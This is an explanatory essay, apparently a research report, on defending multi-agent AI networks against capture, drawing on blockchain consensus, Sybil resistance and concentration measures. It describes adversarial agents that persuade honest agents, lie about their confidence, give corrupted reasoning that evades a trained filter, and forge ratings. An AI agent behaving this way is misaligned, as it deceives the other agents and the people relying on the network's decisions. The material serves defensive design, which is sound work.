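# Keeping networks of AI agents from being captured: lessons from decentralized ledgers

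## What ledgers and agent networks share, and what capture means

A distributed ledger is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies, without a central bookkeeper. A blockchain, the most common kind, groups the transactions into blocks, and each block contains a digital fingerprint (a hash) of the one before it. Bitcoin and Ethereum are the best-known examples. Their designers wanted a system that no single party could control, but a few operators now hold much of the control.

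*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's government, describes an AI agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act, observe the result and repeat. An agent network forms when agents that belong to several parties exchange messages, work, votes or payments without one agreed owner. Like ledgers, agent networks have to produce common results among strangers, some of whom may cheat, so it is worth studying how ledgers have fared. But the comparison has a serious weakness, because agents often judge work that is hard to check, whereas the computers that keep a ledger agree on records that any of them can check.

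### How a ledger works when anyone can join

In 2008, *Bitcoin*, by the pseudonymous Nakamoto, described electronic cash that people could send to each other without a bank. Digital money is easy to copy, so a payment system has to stop people from spending the same coin twice. Banks do this by keeping the authoritative list of balances. Nakamoto instead used a network of computers that timestamp transactions and link them into one public chain. *SoK*, a survey of blockchain decentralization by Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias (2022), names two core security properties of such a ledger: safety, meaning all honest users hold the same settled record, and liveness, meaning new transactions keep entering it.

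Anyone may connect a computer to Bitcoin without giving a name, so one person could pose as thousands of computers. This rules out settling disagreements by giving each computer one vote. Douceur named the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). In a Sybil attack, one controller presents many identities that look independent. Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

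In the proof, two newcomers can show that they are distinct only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. But a party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can solve ten puzzles at once, and so hold ten identities. If the network tests newcomers one after another, even a weak attacker can use the same machine for every test and collect identities without limit. Vouching fails too, because an attacker who already holds enough identities to admit a newcomer can admit any number of others. If each bad controller can pose as ten, a network that tolerates bad behaviour from a third of its identities tolerates it from only a thirtieth of its controllers.

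Ledgers get around this result by counting a scarce resource instead of identities, so the number of names a holder of that resource uses doesn't matter.

Under proof of work, the resource is computing power. Computers compete to find a number that, when combined with the new block's contents and run through a hash function, gives an output beginning with a set number of zero bits. Trial and error is the only practical method, and each extra zero bit doubles the expected number of tries, but anyone can check a solution with a single calculation. A party with a tenth of the network's computing power therefore wins about a tenth of the blocks, however many identities it uses. To change an old entry, an attacker has to redo the work for the block containing it and every block after that.

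Proof of stake uses money instead. Participants lock up tokens as their stake, and their votes count in proportion to it. On Ethereum, according to Consensys' *Proof of stake*, a guide for people who run the software, a participant must stake 32 ETH (Ethereum's currency), and the protocol penalizes malicious behaviour. Someone with 3,200 ETH can open a hundred accounts of 32 ETH each, but together they carry only the voting weight of 3,200 ETH. Both methods also require the resource continuously, since every block takes new work and the stake stays locked, which closes the loophole of using one machine for test after test.

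Neither method ensures that the resource is widely held. A party that buys most of the computing power, or enough of the stake, gains the influence that comes with it without breaking any rule.

Miners run the machines that do proof of work, and they earn new coins and fees for each block they win. A small miner might wait years to win a block alone, so most join a mining pool, which combines its members' computing power and divides the income according to what each contributed. The pool's operator usually decides what goes into the blocks.

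Under proof of stake, validators take the place of miners. They propose blocks and vote on the blocks that others propose. Token owners who do not want to run a validator can delegate their stake to someone who takes part on their behalf. On some ledgers, token holders vote for the delegates who create the blocks (Zhang, Ma and Liu, 2022, *SoK*). Ovezik and colleagues count owned and delegated power separately because a pool operator may direct a great deal of power while owning little of it.

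Block production means choosing which waiting transactions enter the next block and in what order. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots and picks one validator at random to propose a block in each, though many validators use ready-made blocks from specialist builders. *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, part of Ethereum's documentation, describes a block as final once validators with 66% of all staked ETH have agreed on it.

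### An agent network, by example

Agent networks have no settled form yet. One of the more developed designs is *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for how agents from different companies find and deal with each other. It proposes three blockchain registries, one each for identities, reputation and validation (independent checks of an agent's work).

Suppose a retailer wants a supply contract checked for unusual clauses. The retailer's agent searches the identity registry, where agents from many companies list what they offer, and finds several that review contracts. It compares their ratings, picks one from a legal software firm, and pays for the job. The firm's agent delivers a review and asks for validation. Seven agents from other companies examine the review, and if at least five approve, a program on the blockchain records a pass. The retailer's agent then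 posts a rating for the next customer to see.

Much of this is still a plan. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They counted 173,473 registered agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that named a service. They found no validation registry in operation, so nothing yet corresponded to the vote of seven.

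The Sybil problem, by contrast, already affects agent networks. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, notes that creating another agent identity costs almost nothing. Giving newcomers very little weight does not solve this, because enough of them can still outweigh the established members. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, reported 1.5 million agents within days. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that 17,000 people owned them, an average of about 88 agents each. A Wiz researcher told Fortune (2026) that he could register a million agents in minutes.

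ERC-8004 has not applied the ledgers' remedy to its ratings. In the contracts that Xiong and colleagues studied, anyone except an agent's owner or operator could rate it without putting up a stake or having dealt with it before. An owner could avoid this restriction by opening a new wallet. A pre-launch draft of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, had clients get the agent's permission before rating it, but acknowledged that Sybil attacks were still possible. The contracts leave out this permission step. The underlying blockchain resists Sybil attacks on its own records, but that doesn't show how many people are behind the ratings.

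### Where the comparison is weakest

A computer that keeps a copy of a ledger can check for itself that a new block's signatures match, that nobody has spent a coin twice and that the puzzle solution is right. Every honest computer gets the same answer, and a dishonest minority cannot persuade any of them to accept a false signature.

The contract review cannot be tested this way. Two competent lawyers may disagree about it, and Reid and colleagues identify law as a field where checking an agent's output requires a qualified practitioner. Long-range planning is even harder to check because there is no known best plan to compare against. Cryptographic tools do not currently solve this problem. Singh, Lu and colleagues note in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* that existing proof schemes require contributions that an algorithm can verify.

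An attacker needs weight to corrupt a ledger's record, but persuasion may be enough to corrupt a network of agents that judge each other's work. Reid and colleagues cite research in which one persuasive adversarial agent, placed in a debate among several agents, lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30% of the group to a false answer. A designer who counts only the agents under an attacker's control will therefore underestimate the danger, because some honest agents will be persuaded to vote the attacker's way.

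The difficulty applies to only some of what agents do. Payments, registry entries and vote counts are ordinary ledger records, and automated tests can check much software, so the lessons from ledgers should apply to these fairly directly. Recording a judgement on a blockchain does not make it as easy to check, though, because the blockchain permanently preserves a rating whether or not the job took place. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of the ratings on each of the three chains they studied had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

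### Four kinds of capture

Capture means that one party, or a few acting together, gains the power to halt, censor, steer or rewrite what a network does against the interests of its other members. It takes four main forms.

**Halting the network.** Ethereum needs votes from about two thirds of the stake to make a block final. A group with somewhat more than a third can therefore prevent finality by not voting, at least until the penalties for absence reduce its stake enough. In the contract example, where a pass takes five approvals out of seven, three validators that never answer can block every verdict. If a single company runs the payment service, it could stop the trade by switching the service off.

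**Censoring some members** means shutting out chosen participants while the network keeps running. Miners with most of the computing power can leave one customer's payments out of their blocks and refuse to build on any block that includes those payments. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) describes agent registries ranging from centralized ones to directories that spread the lookup over many machines. The operator of a centralized registry can delete a competitor's listing.

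Attackers can use ratings to censor an agent without the operator's help. The ERC-8004 contracts put almost no limit on the value of a rating and summarize ratings by their plain average. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single fake rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero, and buyers who sort by average rating would no longer find the agent.

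A miner with most of the network's computing power can falsify results by paying for goods, collecting them, and then publishing a longer chain that omits the payment. The miner cannot spend other people's coins without their signatures.

Agents that rely on ratings have less protection. Even if a registry capped ratings at 100, an agent with *n* ratings averaging *m* could reach a threshold *t* by adding *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would thus need four perfect ratings to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median rated agent on each chain needed just one, costing 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for safer payments between agents, points out that a buyer's agent that turns such a score directly into a payment decision can put any amount at risk,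 since nothing in the rating system limits the loss. Validation could be captured in the same way if one party controlled five of the seven validators.

**Changing the rules or rewards.** Zhang and colleagues observe that most blockchain projects have a foundation or a group of developers with disproportionate influence over decisions. A change to the software can alter who earns what. In the contract example, whoever controls the validation program could reduce the number of required approvals from five to three, or send the fees to favoured validators.

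Rules can also change without a formal decision. Reid and colleagues use the term "substrate capture" for a group of agents gaining outsized influence over the shared infrastructure and using that influence to entrench itself. For example, well-rated agents attract more work, which brings them more ratings, so their lead grows regardless of their quality. Reid and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed agents capturing their infrastructure at scale, so the concern is theoretical so far. Control over the rules still deserves particular attention because it can make the other three kinds of capture permissible under the network's own procedures.

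### Concentration and capture

A network is concentrated if a few parties could take control of it by acting together, and captured if they do. If three competing mining pools hold most of a ledger's computing power, the ledger is concentrated, but its users suffer no harm until the pools coordinate. A single party that holds enough power by itself can capture the network whenever it decides to.

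Concentration and capture require different evidence. To show concentration, an analyst adds up shares, for example to find the smallest number of controllers who could together compromise the system (the Nakamoto coefficient). Ovezik and colleagues propose a test of this kind, which a blockchain fails if one legal person controls enough of any layer to violate a property such as safety or liveness. It doesn't check whether anyone has done so. To show capture, an analyst has to find traces of joint action, such as payments that never get into a block, votes that always move together, or ratings that repeat the same text.

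The ERC-8004 data show that recorded ownership can differ greatly from actual control. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the registered agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base, but part of this concentration comes from how agents are registered. One platform's account on Base received 6,975 agent identities at registration and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses.

Ownership on BNB Smart Chain is far less concentrated by the same measure, with the top 1% holding 12.1% of agents. But only 76 reviewers wrote all of its 29,444 ratings, and Xiong and colleagues flagged 59.2% of those reviewers as probable Sybils because their wallets shared a first source of funds. The flagged reviewers wrote 96.3% of the ratings, and removing them left 77.9% of the rated agents with no ratings. Across the three chains, linked accounts gave the same scores and tags to long lists of agents, which fits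 automated seeding better than independent opinion.

This is evidence of joint action, and so of capture, but not proof. An exchange that pays many customers from one wallet can leave a similar funding trail, and Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether the ratings led any buyer to lose money.

Moltbook's database was open to the internet, and Wiz found that any visitor could rewrite any post on the site and take over any agent's account. Wiz changed a post to confirm the flaw and helped the operators close it within hours. Its report documents that one test but no takeover by anyone else.

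## Setting how many bad agents the network must survive

A protocol for joint decisions works reliably only while bad participants hold less than a certain share of the votes, called the fault threshold. A designer has to settle this threshold early because it determines how many agents to recruit and how many votes to wait for. Ledgers whose participants vote usually have a threshold of one third. Under proof of work it is one half, although cheating can become profitable well below that.

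The theory makes no assumption about what bad participants do. A participant with a Byzantine fault may fall silent, send false information, or tell one peer yes and another no. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them try to confuse the rest. If the messages are unsigned, the problem can be solved only when more than two thirds of the generals are loyal, so three generals cannot cope with even one traitor.

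### Where the one-third limit comes from

Signatures stop participants from forging each other's messages, but the limit is still one third on a network where messages can arrive late. This limit follows from counting votes. Let *n* be the number of participants and *f* the number of Byzantine participants the network must survive.

The *f* bad participants may never answer, so a protocol that waits for more than *n* − *f* votes could wait forever. But nobody can tell a silent participant from a slow one. *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov, 2010) points out that the missing participants may only have a congested connection, in which case all *f* bad ones may be among those that voted.

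Now suppose that two decisions each have *n* − *f* votes behind them. That makes 2(*n* − *f*) votes from only *n* participants, so at least 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f* participants voted for both. Bad participants may vote for two conflicting decisions, but honest ones will not. To rule out a conflict, the overlap must include at least one honest participant, so it needs at least *f* + 1 members:

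*n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, and therefore *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

A network of ten can survive three bad participants. Each decision takes seven votes (the quorum), any two quorums share at least four members, and at least one of those four is honest. With nine participants and three bad ones, the protocol could count on only six votes. Two groups of six might then share only the three bad participants, who could vote with three honest participants for one decision and with the other three for its opposite.

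If participants can crash but never lie, an overlap of one is enough, and the network needs only *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1. Tolerating three crashes therefore takes seven participants, while tolerating three liars takes ten. Adding an eleventh or twelfth participant doesn't let the network tolerate more liars, because a fourth liar requires 13.

The derivation assumes that every participant can reach every other. If some cannot, the network must also stay connected after any 2*f* participants are removed, a condition that *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) takes from earlier theory. A network whose agents communicate only through one central agent fails this condition even for a single bad participant. The count also assumes that faults are independent, and it must be of controllers rather than agents.

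### Safety, liveness and the size of the quorum

The overlap argument establishes safety, which *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) defines for agents as no two of them ever committing to incompatible acts. The protocol in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* provides both safety and liveness, meaning that the network keeps reaching decisions, as long as fewer than a third of the *n* participants are faulty in the sense above. The most it can tolerate is (*n* − 1)/3, rounded down.

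The protocol's safety holds no matter how late messages arrive. Liveness needs some assumption about timing, because no protocol is guaranteed to finish if the network can delay messages indefinitely. Attackers usually find it easier to slow honest machines down than to take them over, so if safety also depended on timing, a flood of traffic might be enough to produce conflicting decisions.

A designer can trade one property for the other by changing the quorum. With ten participants, the numbers are as follows.

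| Votes needed for a decision | Bad participants who could cause two conflicting decisions | Silent participants who could halt the network |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |

Seven protects equally against contradictory records and pauses. Eight may be better where a contradictory record would do more damage than a pause, as with large payments.

Ethereum needs votes from two thirds of the stake to finalize blocks, so holders of more than a third can delay finality by not voting, until the penalties for inactivity shrink their stake. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* lists what else large holders could do.

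An attacker with 34% of the stake could also try to finalize two conflicting chains by voting for both and steering half of the honest stake onto each, which gives each chain 34% + 33% = 67%. This requires some control over when messages arrive. The attacker would also lose the entire 34%, because Ethereum destroys the stake of validators that vote twice.

An attacker with more than half of the stake decides which branch the other validators follow, and so can exclude or reorder transactions. An attacker with two thirds can also finalize any chain without help and replace history that was already final. The protocol has no defense against this, so the remaining users would have to agree among themselves to abandon the attacker's chain.

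### Proof of work: half the computing power, or less

Bitcoin's miners extend the longest chain they know of instead of voting, so an attacker can rewrite the record only by building a chain that overtakes the existing one. Nakamoto calculated that an attacker who has a share *α* of the computing power, below one half, and starts *z* blocks behind has probability (*α*/(1 − *α*))^*z* of ever catching up. With 30% of the power and six blocks to make up, the chance is about 0.6%. At one half, catching up becomes certain. A pool with a majority can also ignore everyone else's blocks and collect all the rewards.

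Miners can profit from breaking the rules with much less than half. The usual belief was that a pool with 30% of the power would earn 30% of the rewards at best, until Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, described a strategy called selfish mining. It works like this:

1. The pool finds a block, keeps it secret and starts working on the next one. Other miners go on working from the old end of the chain.
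2. If the others find a block while the pool is only one ahead, the pool immediately publishes its own. Two branches of equal length now compete, and each miner works on the one that arrived first.
3. If the pool finds a second block before the others find any, it continues in secret. While its lead is comfortable, it releases one block for each block that the others find.
4. Once the lead has shrunk to a single block, the pool publishes everything. Its branch is longer, so everyone switches to it, and the others lose the rewards for the blocks they had found in the meantime.

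The pool wastes some work too, but the honest miners waste proportionally more. Whether the strategy pays depends on *γ*, the share of honest miners who build on the pool's block when the branches are tied. It pays when

*α* > (1 − *γ*)/(3 − 2*γ*).

The threshold is one third if no honest miner sides with the pool and one quarter if half of them do. If all of them do, a pool of any size gains. By Eyal and Sirer's revenue formula, a pool with 30% of the power would earn 27.3% of the rewards in the first case, 32.7% in the second and 38.1% in the third.

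A pool can raise *γ* by connecting many extra computers that do no mining and only pass on its blocks quickly. Proof of work doesn't prevent this Sybil attack on the way messages spread, because it makes only mining expensive. Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose at random between branches of equal length, which would fix *γ* at one half and the threshold at a quarter.

Eyal and Sirer also predicted that a selfish pool above the threshold would keep growing until it had a majority, because each member earns more as the pool gets larger. They based this on a model in which miners care only about revenue. They acknowledged that some miners might refuse out of fairness or to protect the currency, but expected few to do so.

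Proof of stake has similar problems. In *Max Attestation Matters*, Zhang, Li and Duan found an attack that makes honest Ethereum validators pay inactivity penalties even though they follow the rules. An attacker with 29.6% of the stake could run it continuously. Other researchers showed that an attacker with 30% of the stake could push an honest block out of the chain by withholding a block and its votes for one slot, and later research showed that 2% was enough. Ethereum now gives extra weight to blocks that arrive on time, which defeats the simple version of this attack.

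A designer therefore has to work out both the share at which the protocol breaks and the share at which cheating starts to benefit the cheaters. If the second is lower, members have a reason to pool their power before anyone can take over.

### How well language models reach agreement

The theorem proves that a suitable protocol exists. Ledger software follows such a protocol exactly, but agents that negotiate in ordinary language follow a prompt, and may follow it badly even when they are all honest.

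In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a simple task. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to agree on one of the starting numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had any reason to prefer a particular number. In every round, the agents sent each other a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop.

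Only 41.6% of 600 runs without attackers ended in valid agreement. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, reached it in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four agents agreed more often (46.6%) than groups of sixteen (33.3%). Warning the larger model that attackers might be present, when none were, reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four attackers to eight honest agents. Agreement became even rarer. Most failures were runs that reached the deadline undecided, and the group seldom ended on a wrong or split result, so the attackers damaged liveness far more than safety. However, the simulator made the attackers send the same message to everyone, which made them weaker than Byzantine attackers can be.

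Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with fifteen honest agents on a small Llama model. In theory such a group can withstand seven attackers, but agreement broke down with far fewer. In one set of trials, with ten per setting, the agents agreed seven times with no attackers, once with two and three times with four.

A small piece of ordinary code solved the problem by sorting the numbers each agent had received and removing the *f* highest and *f* lowest before the model saw them. Agreement rose to about 100%. The filter also worked when the experimenters set *f* to six but used fewer attackers, which is useful because a designer rarely knows the exact number. For decisions that can be expressed as numbers or fixed options, it makes sense to have models supply the opinions and use code to reach agreement.

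These models were small, and the strongest current ones may negotiate better. But an experiment described below shows that a stronger model does not make up for a bad voting rule.

### Why results above one third do not refute the theorem

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reported that consensus held with six "malicious" agents out of seven, far above one third. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the group's answer was right 70% to 90% of the time, depending on which agents could talk to each other. On questions about whether a request was safe to answer, it was right 10% to 90% of the time.

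The malicious agents did not attack anything, however. They ran on an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with the same prompt as the honest agent. Each task had only ten questions, chosen because weaker models tend to get them wrong. Even so, the seven agents averaged at least 63% on the mathematics task before exchanging any messages. The honest agent gave only a seventh of the answers, so the other six must have been right more than half the time on average.

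Zheng and colleagues then let agents adopt the answer of any neighbour with higher confidence, and reached 100% with one version of the method. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the same idea in groups of four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker that lied about its confidence by always claiming to be fully certain. On 100 harder mathematics problems, the majority answer was right for only 35% to 43%, although the strong agents had solved about 80% on their own.

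In Lee and colleagues' alternative, each agent scores its own answer and those of its neighbours, discards up to *F* of the neighbours' answers that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. With this method, the majority was right on 79% to 80% of the same problems.

They repeated the test with three attackers and four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model that solved every problem in the set alone. Under the confidence rule, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10%. When the honest agents judged answers for themselves, their accuracy fell only to 93%, although attackers made up 43% of the group.

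*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a system designed to work even if up to half its agents are bad. Worker agents write answers, and evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, because a minority of extreme scores can move it only a limited distance. DecentLLMs reached 71% accuracy on 100 difficult exam questions. By assuming which answer would have won, Jo and Park estimated that systems that vote on a single leader's answer would reach 64% with a two-thirds vote and 50% with a majority vote.

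In a test on one question with eight honest evaluators, the system chose a correct answer when there were six bad evaluators. With seven, it chose the attackers' answer, even though most evaluators were still honest. The attack was also easy to spot, because the bad workers had put advertisements and altered numbers into their answers.

None of this contradicts the one-third limit. Under the theorem, once a third or more of the participants are bad, every protocol has some attack that can defeat it, though other attacks may fail. Anand and Pappas's filter also kept working beyond the limit. They explain that their attackers pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and that a cleverer attacker could propose values within the honest range.

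Unlike the generals, the mathematics agents also had a way to judge an answer without relying on the vote. An agent that can solve a problem or check a solution can reject six wrong answers, much as a computer rejects a false signature. The generals cannot tell from the plan alone whether to attack or retreat, and they only need to make the same choice.

DecentLLMs also assumes that every message arrives within a known time, which the theorem's setting does not allow. That assumption makes a higher threshold possible, but an attacker who can delay honest agents' messages may make the system fail without controlling half of its agents.

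### When honest agents disagree

The one-third limit ensures that everyone receives the same decision, but that decision may still be bad. This matters most for judgement tasks, where honest agents may disagree.

In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found that their own protocol could certify a view most honest agents had rejected, even when only two of ten agents were attackers, which is well within the theoretical limit. Eight honest agents had split five to three, with the majority finding the evidence for a claim insufficient. The two attackers joined the minority and produced a tie. The published tie-break rule favoured "support", so the protocol issued a valid certificate for the minority's view.

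Xu and colleagues changed the rule so that a verdict needs a lead of at least one vote. A stricter rule would protect against larger groups of attackers. If up to *f* votes may be bad, the winning side is certain to have won among the honest voters only if its lead is greater than *f*. With ten voters and *f* = 3, the winning side needs at least seven votes, which is also the number the overlap argument requires. Closer votes would have to end without a verdict.

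In tests by Xu and colleagues, the protocol reached a verdict on 72% of tasks when attackers voted without seeing the other answers, and on 64% when attackers could read the honest agents' answers first.

Filtering out bad reasoning is harder than filtering out extreme numbers. Xu and colleagues tested attackers who voted with the honest majority but gave corrupted reasons. A trained language filter that wrongly rejected 5% of honest answers caught at most 8% of the corrupted ones, because honest agents' explanations differed more from each other than from the corrupted ones. A simpler comparison of the wording caught between 38% and 80%.

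### Choosing a threshold for each kind of work

**Payments and registry entries** need the one-third limit and a protocol whose safety does not depend on timing, since a conflicting record could let someone spend the same money twice. The main drawback is the number of messages. In older protocols, every participant sends a message to every other, so a single round with 100 participants takes about 9,900 messages.

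*HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) has participants send their votes to a leader, who combines them into one short proof. The number of messages then grows only in proportion to the number of participants, to roughly 200 per round in the same example. This adds a round of communication, and *Fast-HotStuff* (Jalalzai, Niu and colleagues, 2020) reduces the delay with a two-round version. An agent network that records its payments on an existing blockchain doesn't have to run such a protocol itself, but it takes on that blockchain's threshold.

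**Checkable tasks** need fewer agents. If the buyer's agent can test a result reliably, *f* + 1 workers guarantee at least one honest worker, so surviving three bad workers takes four agents instead of ten. More are advisable if honest workers often make mistakes. The agents exchange fewer messages but do more checking. Automated software tests take little compute, but using a model as the checker takes much more. Lee and colleagues' method takes *n*(1 + 2*T*) model calls for *n* agents and *T* rounds, or 91 calls for seven agents and six rounds, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

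**Judgement tasks** need a lead of more than *f* votes and a fallback for cases without a verdict, such as passing them to a person. If a program on a blockchain counts the votes, as in the contract review described earlier, no validator can report one vote to the buyer and another to the seller. The designer can then set the number of approvals required according to which error is worse. If five of seven validators must approve, it takes five bad validators to force a pass and three to block one. If only four must approve, it takes four to do either.

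Reaching consensus also takes longer on judgement tasks, because each round waits for models to respond. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach consensus regardless of the number of attackers, while simulated systems with a leader became slower with each bad leader they had to replace.

Attackers can also use up the safety margin by persuading honest agents. In a group of ten, a single attacker who wins over three honest agents controls four votes, one more than the group can survive. Designers can reduce this risk by having agents submit their verdicts before they see anyone else's, which also denies attackers the advantage of voting last.

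## Counting the parties that could take control

A fault threshold is a share of the votes, and one controller can hold votes under many names. A designer who chooses a threshold of one third therefore also has to find out how few separate controllers could reach it together. The usual measure for ledgers is the Nakamoto coefficient. It takes minutes to calculate from a list of controllers and their shares, but getting the list right is much harder, as Bitcoin's mining pools show.

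### How to calculate the coefficient

Srinivasan and Lee, in *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017), proposed the measure for Bitcoin and Ethereum. To find it, sort the controllers' shares from largest to smallest and add them up until the total passes the threshold. If the sorted shares are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and the threshold is *t*, then

*N*(*t*) = the smallest *k* for which *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ > *t*.

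If four parties hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the coefficient is 1 at a threshold of one third and 2 at one half. Srinivasan and Lee used 51% as their standard threshold but allowed others. An attacker might need 75% of a currency's exchanges to do serious damage, for example, but only 51% of its miners.

Their procedure for a whole system has three steps:

1. List the essential layers, meaning the parts of the system through which someone could control it.
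2. Calculate the coefficient for each layer, using the threshold that suits it.
3. Take the smallest result, because an attacker who controls one essential layer doesn't need the others.

Srinivasan and Lee applied this count to six layers: mining, the software that nodes run, the developers of that software, exchanges, the countries where nodes are located, and ownership of the coins. Bitcoin and Ethereum both scored 1. Most Bitcoin nodes ran the same program, Bitcoin Core, and 76% of Ethereum nodes ran geth, so a flaw or a malicious change in either program could have compromised its network. Two developers had made more than half of the recorded code changes to geth.

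The result depends heavily on which layers are included. Srinivasan and Lee took no position on whether a single dominant program is really a weakness. They also pointed out that including "founder and spokesman" as a layer gives Ethereum a 1, and that including countries with substantial mining would have given Bitcoin a 1, since most mining then took place in China. A reasonable test for an agent network is to include a layer if controlling it would make any of the four kinds of capture possible, even if nobody votes there.

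### An invented network of 100 agents

In an invented example, a network has 100 agents with one vote each and a fault threshold of one third. Twelve operators run 20, 15, 12, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 2 of the agents. The agents run on three trained AI models, called base models, each from a different provider. The first is used by 55 agents, the second by 30 and the third by 15. One company runs the registry where the agents find each other.

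Breaking the protocol's guarantees takes 34 agents, so counting agents gives a coefficient of 34. The two largest operators run 35 agents between them, so counting operators gives 2. The provider of the most popular base model could pass the threshold alone if it could make the 55 agents that use it act together. The registry company doesn't need any votes, because it can remove any listing it likes. The minimum number of parties needed to take control of the whole network is therefore 1.

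A designer should keep each layer's result as well as the minimum. Replacing the registry with several independent ones would be worthwhile, but the minimum would stay at 1 because of the base model. If the designer then spread the agents over more models, the two largest operators would become the weakest point.

Hidden ownership can change the answer too. Suppose one person secretly owns the operators with 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 agents. None of the five looks important alone, but together they run 35 agents, so the coefficient for operators falls from 2 to 1. If instead the operators with 12 and 10 agents had the same owner, the coefficient would still be 2.

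Treating each layer separately can also make a network look safer than it is. Suppose that in another network of 100 agents, the largest operator runs 20 agents and the second largest runs 10, while the most popular base model serves 20 agents and the second most popular serves 10. Each layer then has a coefficient of at least 3. But the largest operator and the provider of the most popular model could jointly control 40 agents if none of the operator's agents use that model. A designer can check for this by listing every party that could direct each agent, then finding the smallest group of parties that could together direct at least 34 agents.

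### What other measures of concentration leave out

Economists had measures of concentration long before there were ledgers. Applied to the invented network, they give these results.

| Layer | Parties | Coefficient at one third | Coefficient at one half | Gini | HHI | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100 | 34 | 51 | 0 | 100 | 6.64 |
| Operators | 12 | 2 | 4 | 0.34 | 1,148 | 3.32 |
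| Base models | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 4,150 | 1.41 |
| Registry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

The **Gini coefficient** measures inequality as the average gap between the shares of two parties picked at random, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 when all parties have equal shares and approaches 1 when one of many parties holds nearly everything. It is a poor guide to control. The registry is a monopoly but scores 0 because a single party leaves no inequality to measure, and the three base models look more equal than the twelve operators.

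The Gini coefficient also depends on which small parties the analyst includes. Srinivasan and Lee found that it exceeded 0.99 for coin ownership if they counted everyone on Earth, or every address with a tiny balance, so they counted only addresses holding more than about $500,000. They preferred the Nakamoto coefficient partly because it doesn't need this arbitrary cut-off. In one of their examples, 1,000 exchanges have a Gini coefficient of 0.8 and ten miners have one of 0.7. An attacker might need to control 57 exchanges but only three miners, even though the higher Gini coefficient makes the exchanges look like the weak point.

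The **Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI)**, which competition authorities use to judge mergers, is the sum of the squared percentage shares. Squaring gives large parties more weight, and the index ranks the four layers sensibly. But it doesn't take into account the share needed to block decisions. Eight parties with 12.5% each have an HHI of 1,250 and, at a one-third threshold, a Nakamoto coefficient of 3. If one party has 34% and 66 others have 1% each, the HHI is slightly lower, at 1,222, although the largest party can block decisions alone.

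**Entropy** measures how hard it is to guess which party holds a randomly chosen vote. For shares *p*, written as fractions, it is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Raising 2 to that power gives the number of equal-sized parties that would have the same entropy, which is about 10 for the invented network's operators and 2.7 for its base models. Entropy is even more misleading than the HHI for the network where one party holds 34%, because the 66 small parties raise it to the level of a network with 30 equal members.

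The Nakamoto coefficient gives the smallest number of parties that could take control, but it doesn't show how large their shares are or how many different groups could do it. At a threshold of one third, it is 2 when the largest two parties have 17% each, and also 2 when the largest has 33% and needs only a partner with 1%. In the invented network, only one pair of operators could reach the threshold, because the operators with 20 and 12 agents would together fall two short. It is therefore best to publish the individual shares next to the coefficient, so that readers can see how close a single party is to the threshold and which groups to watch.

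### Bitcoin's pools by name

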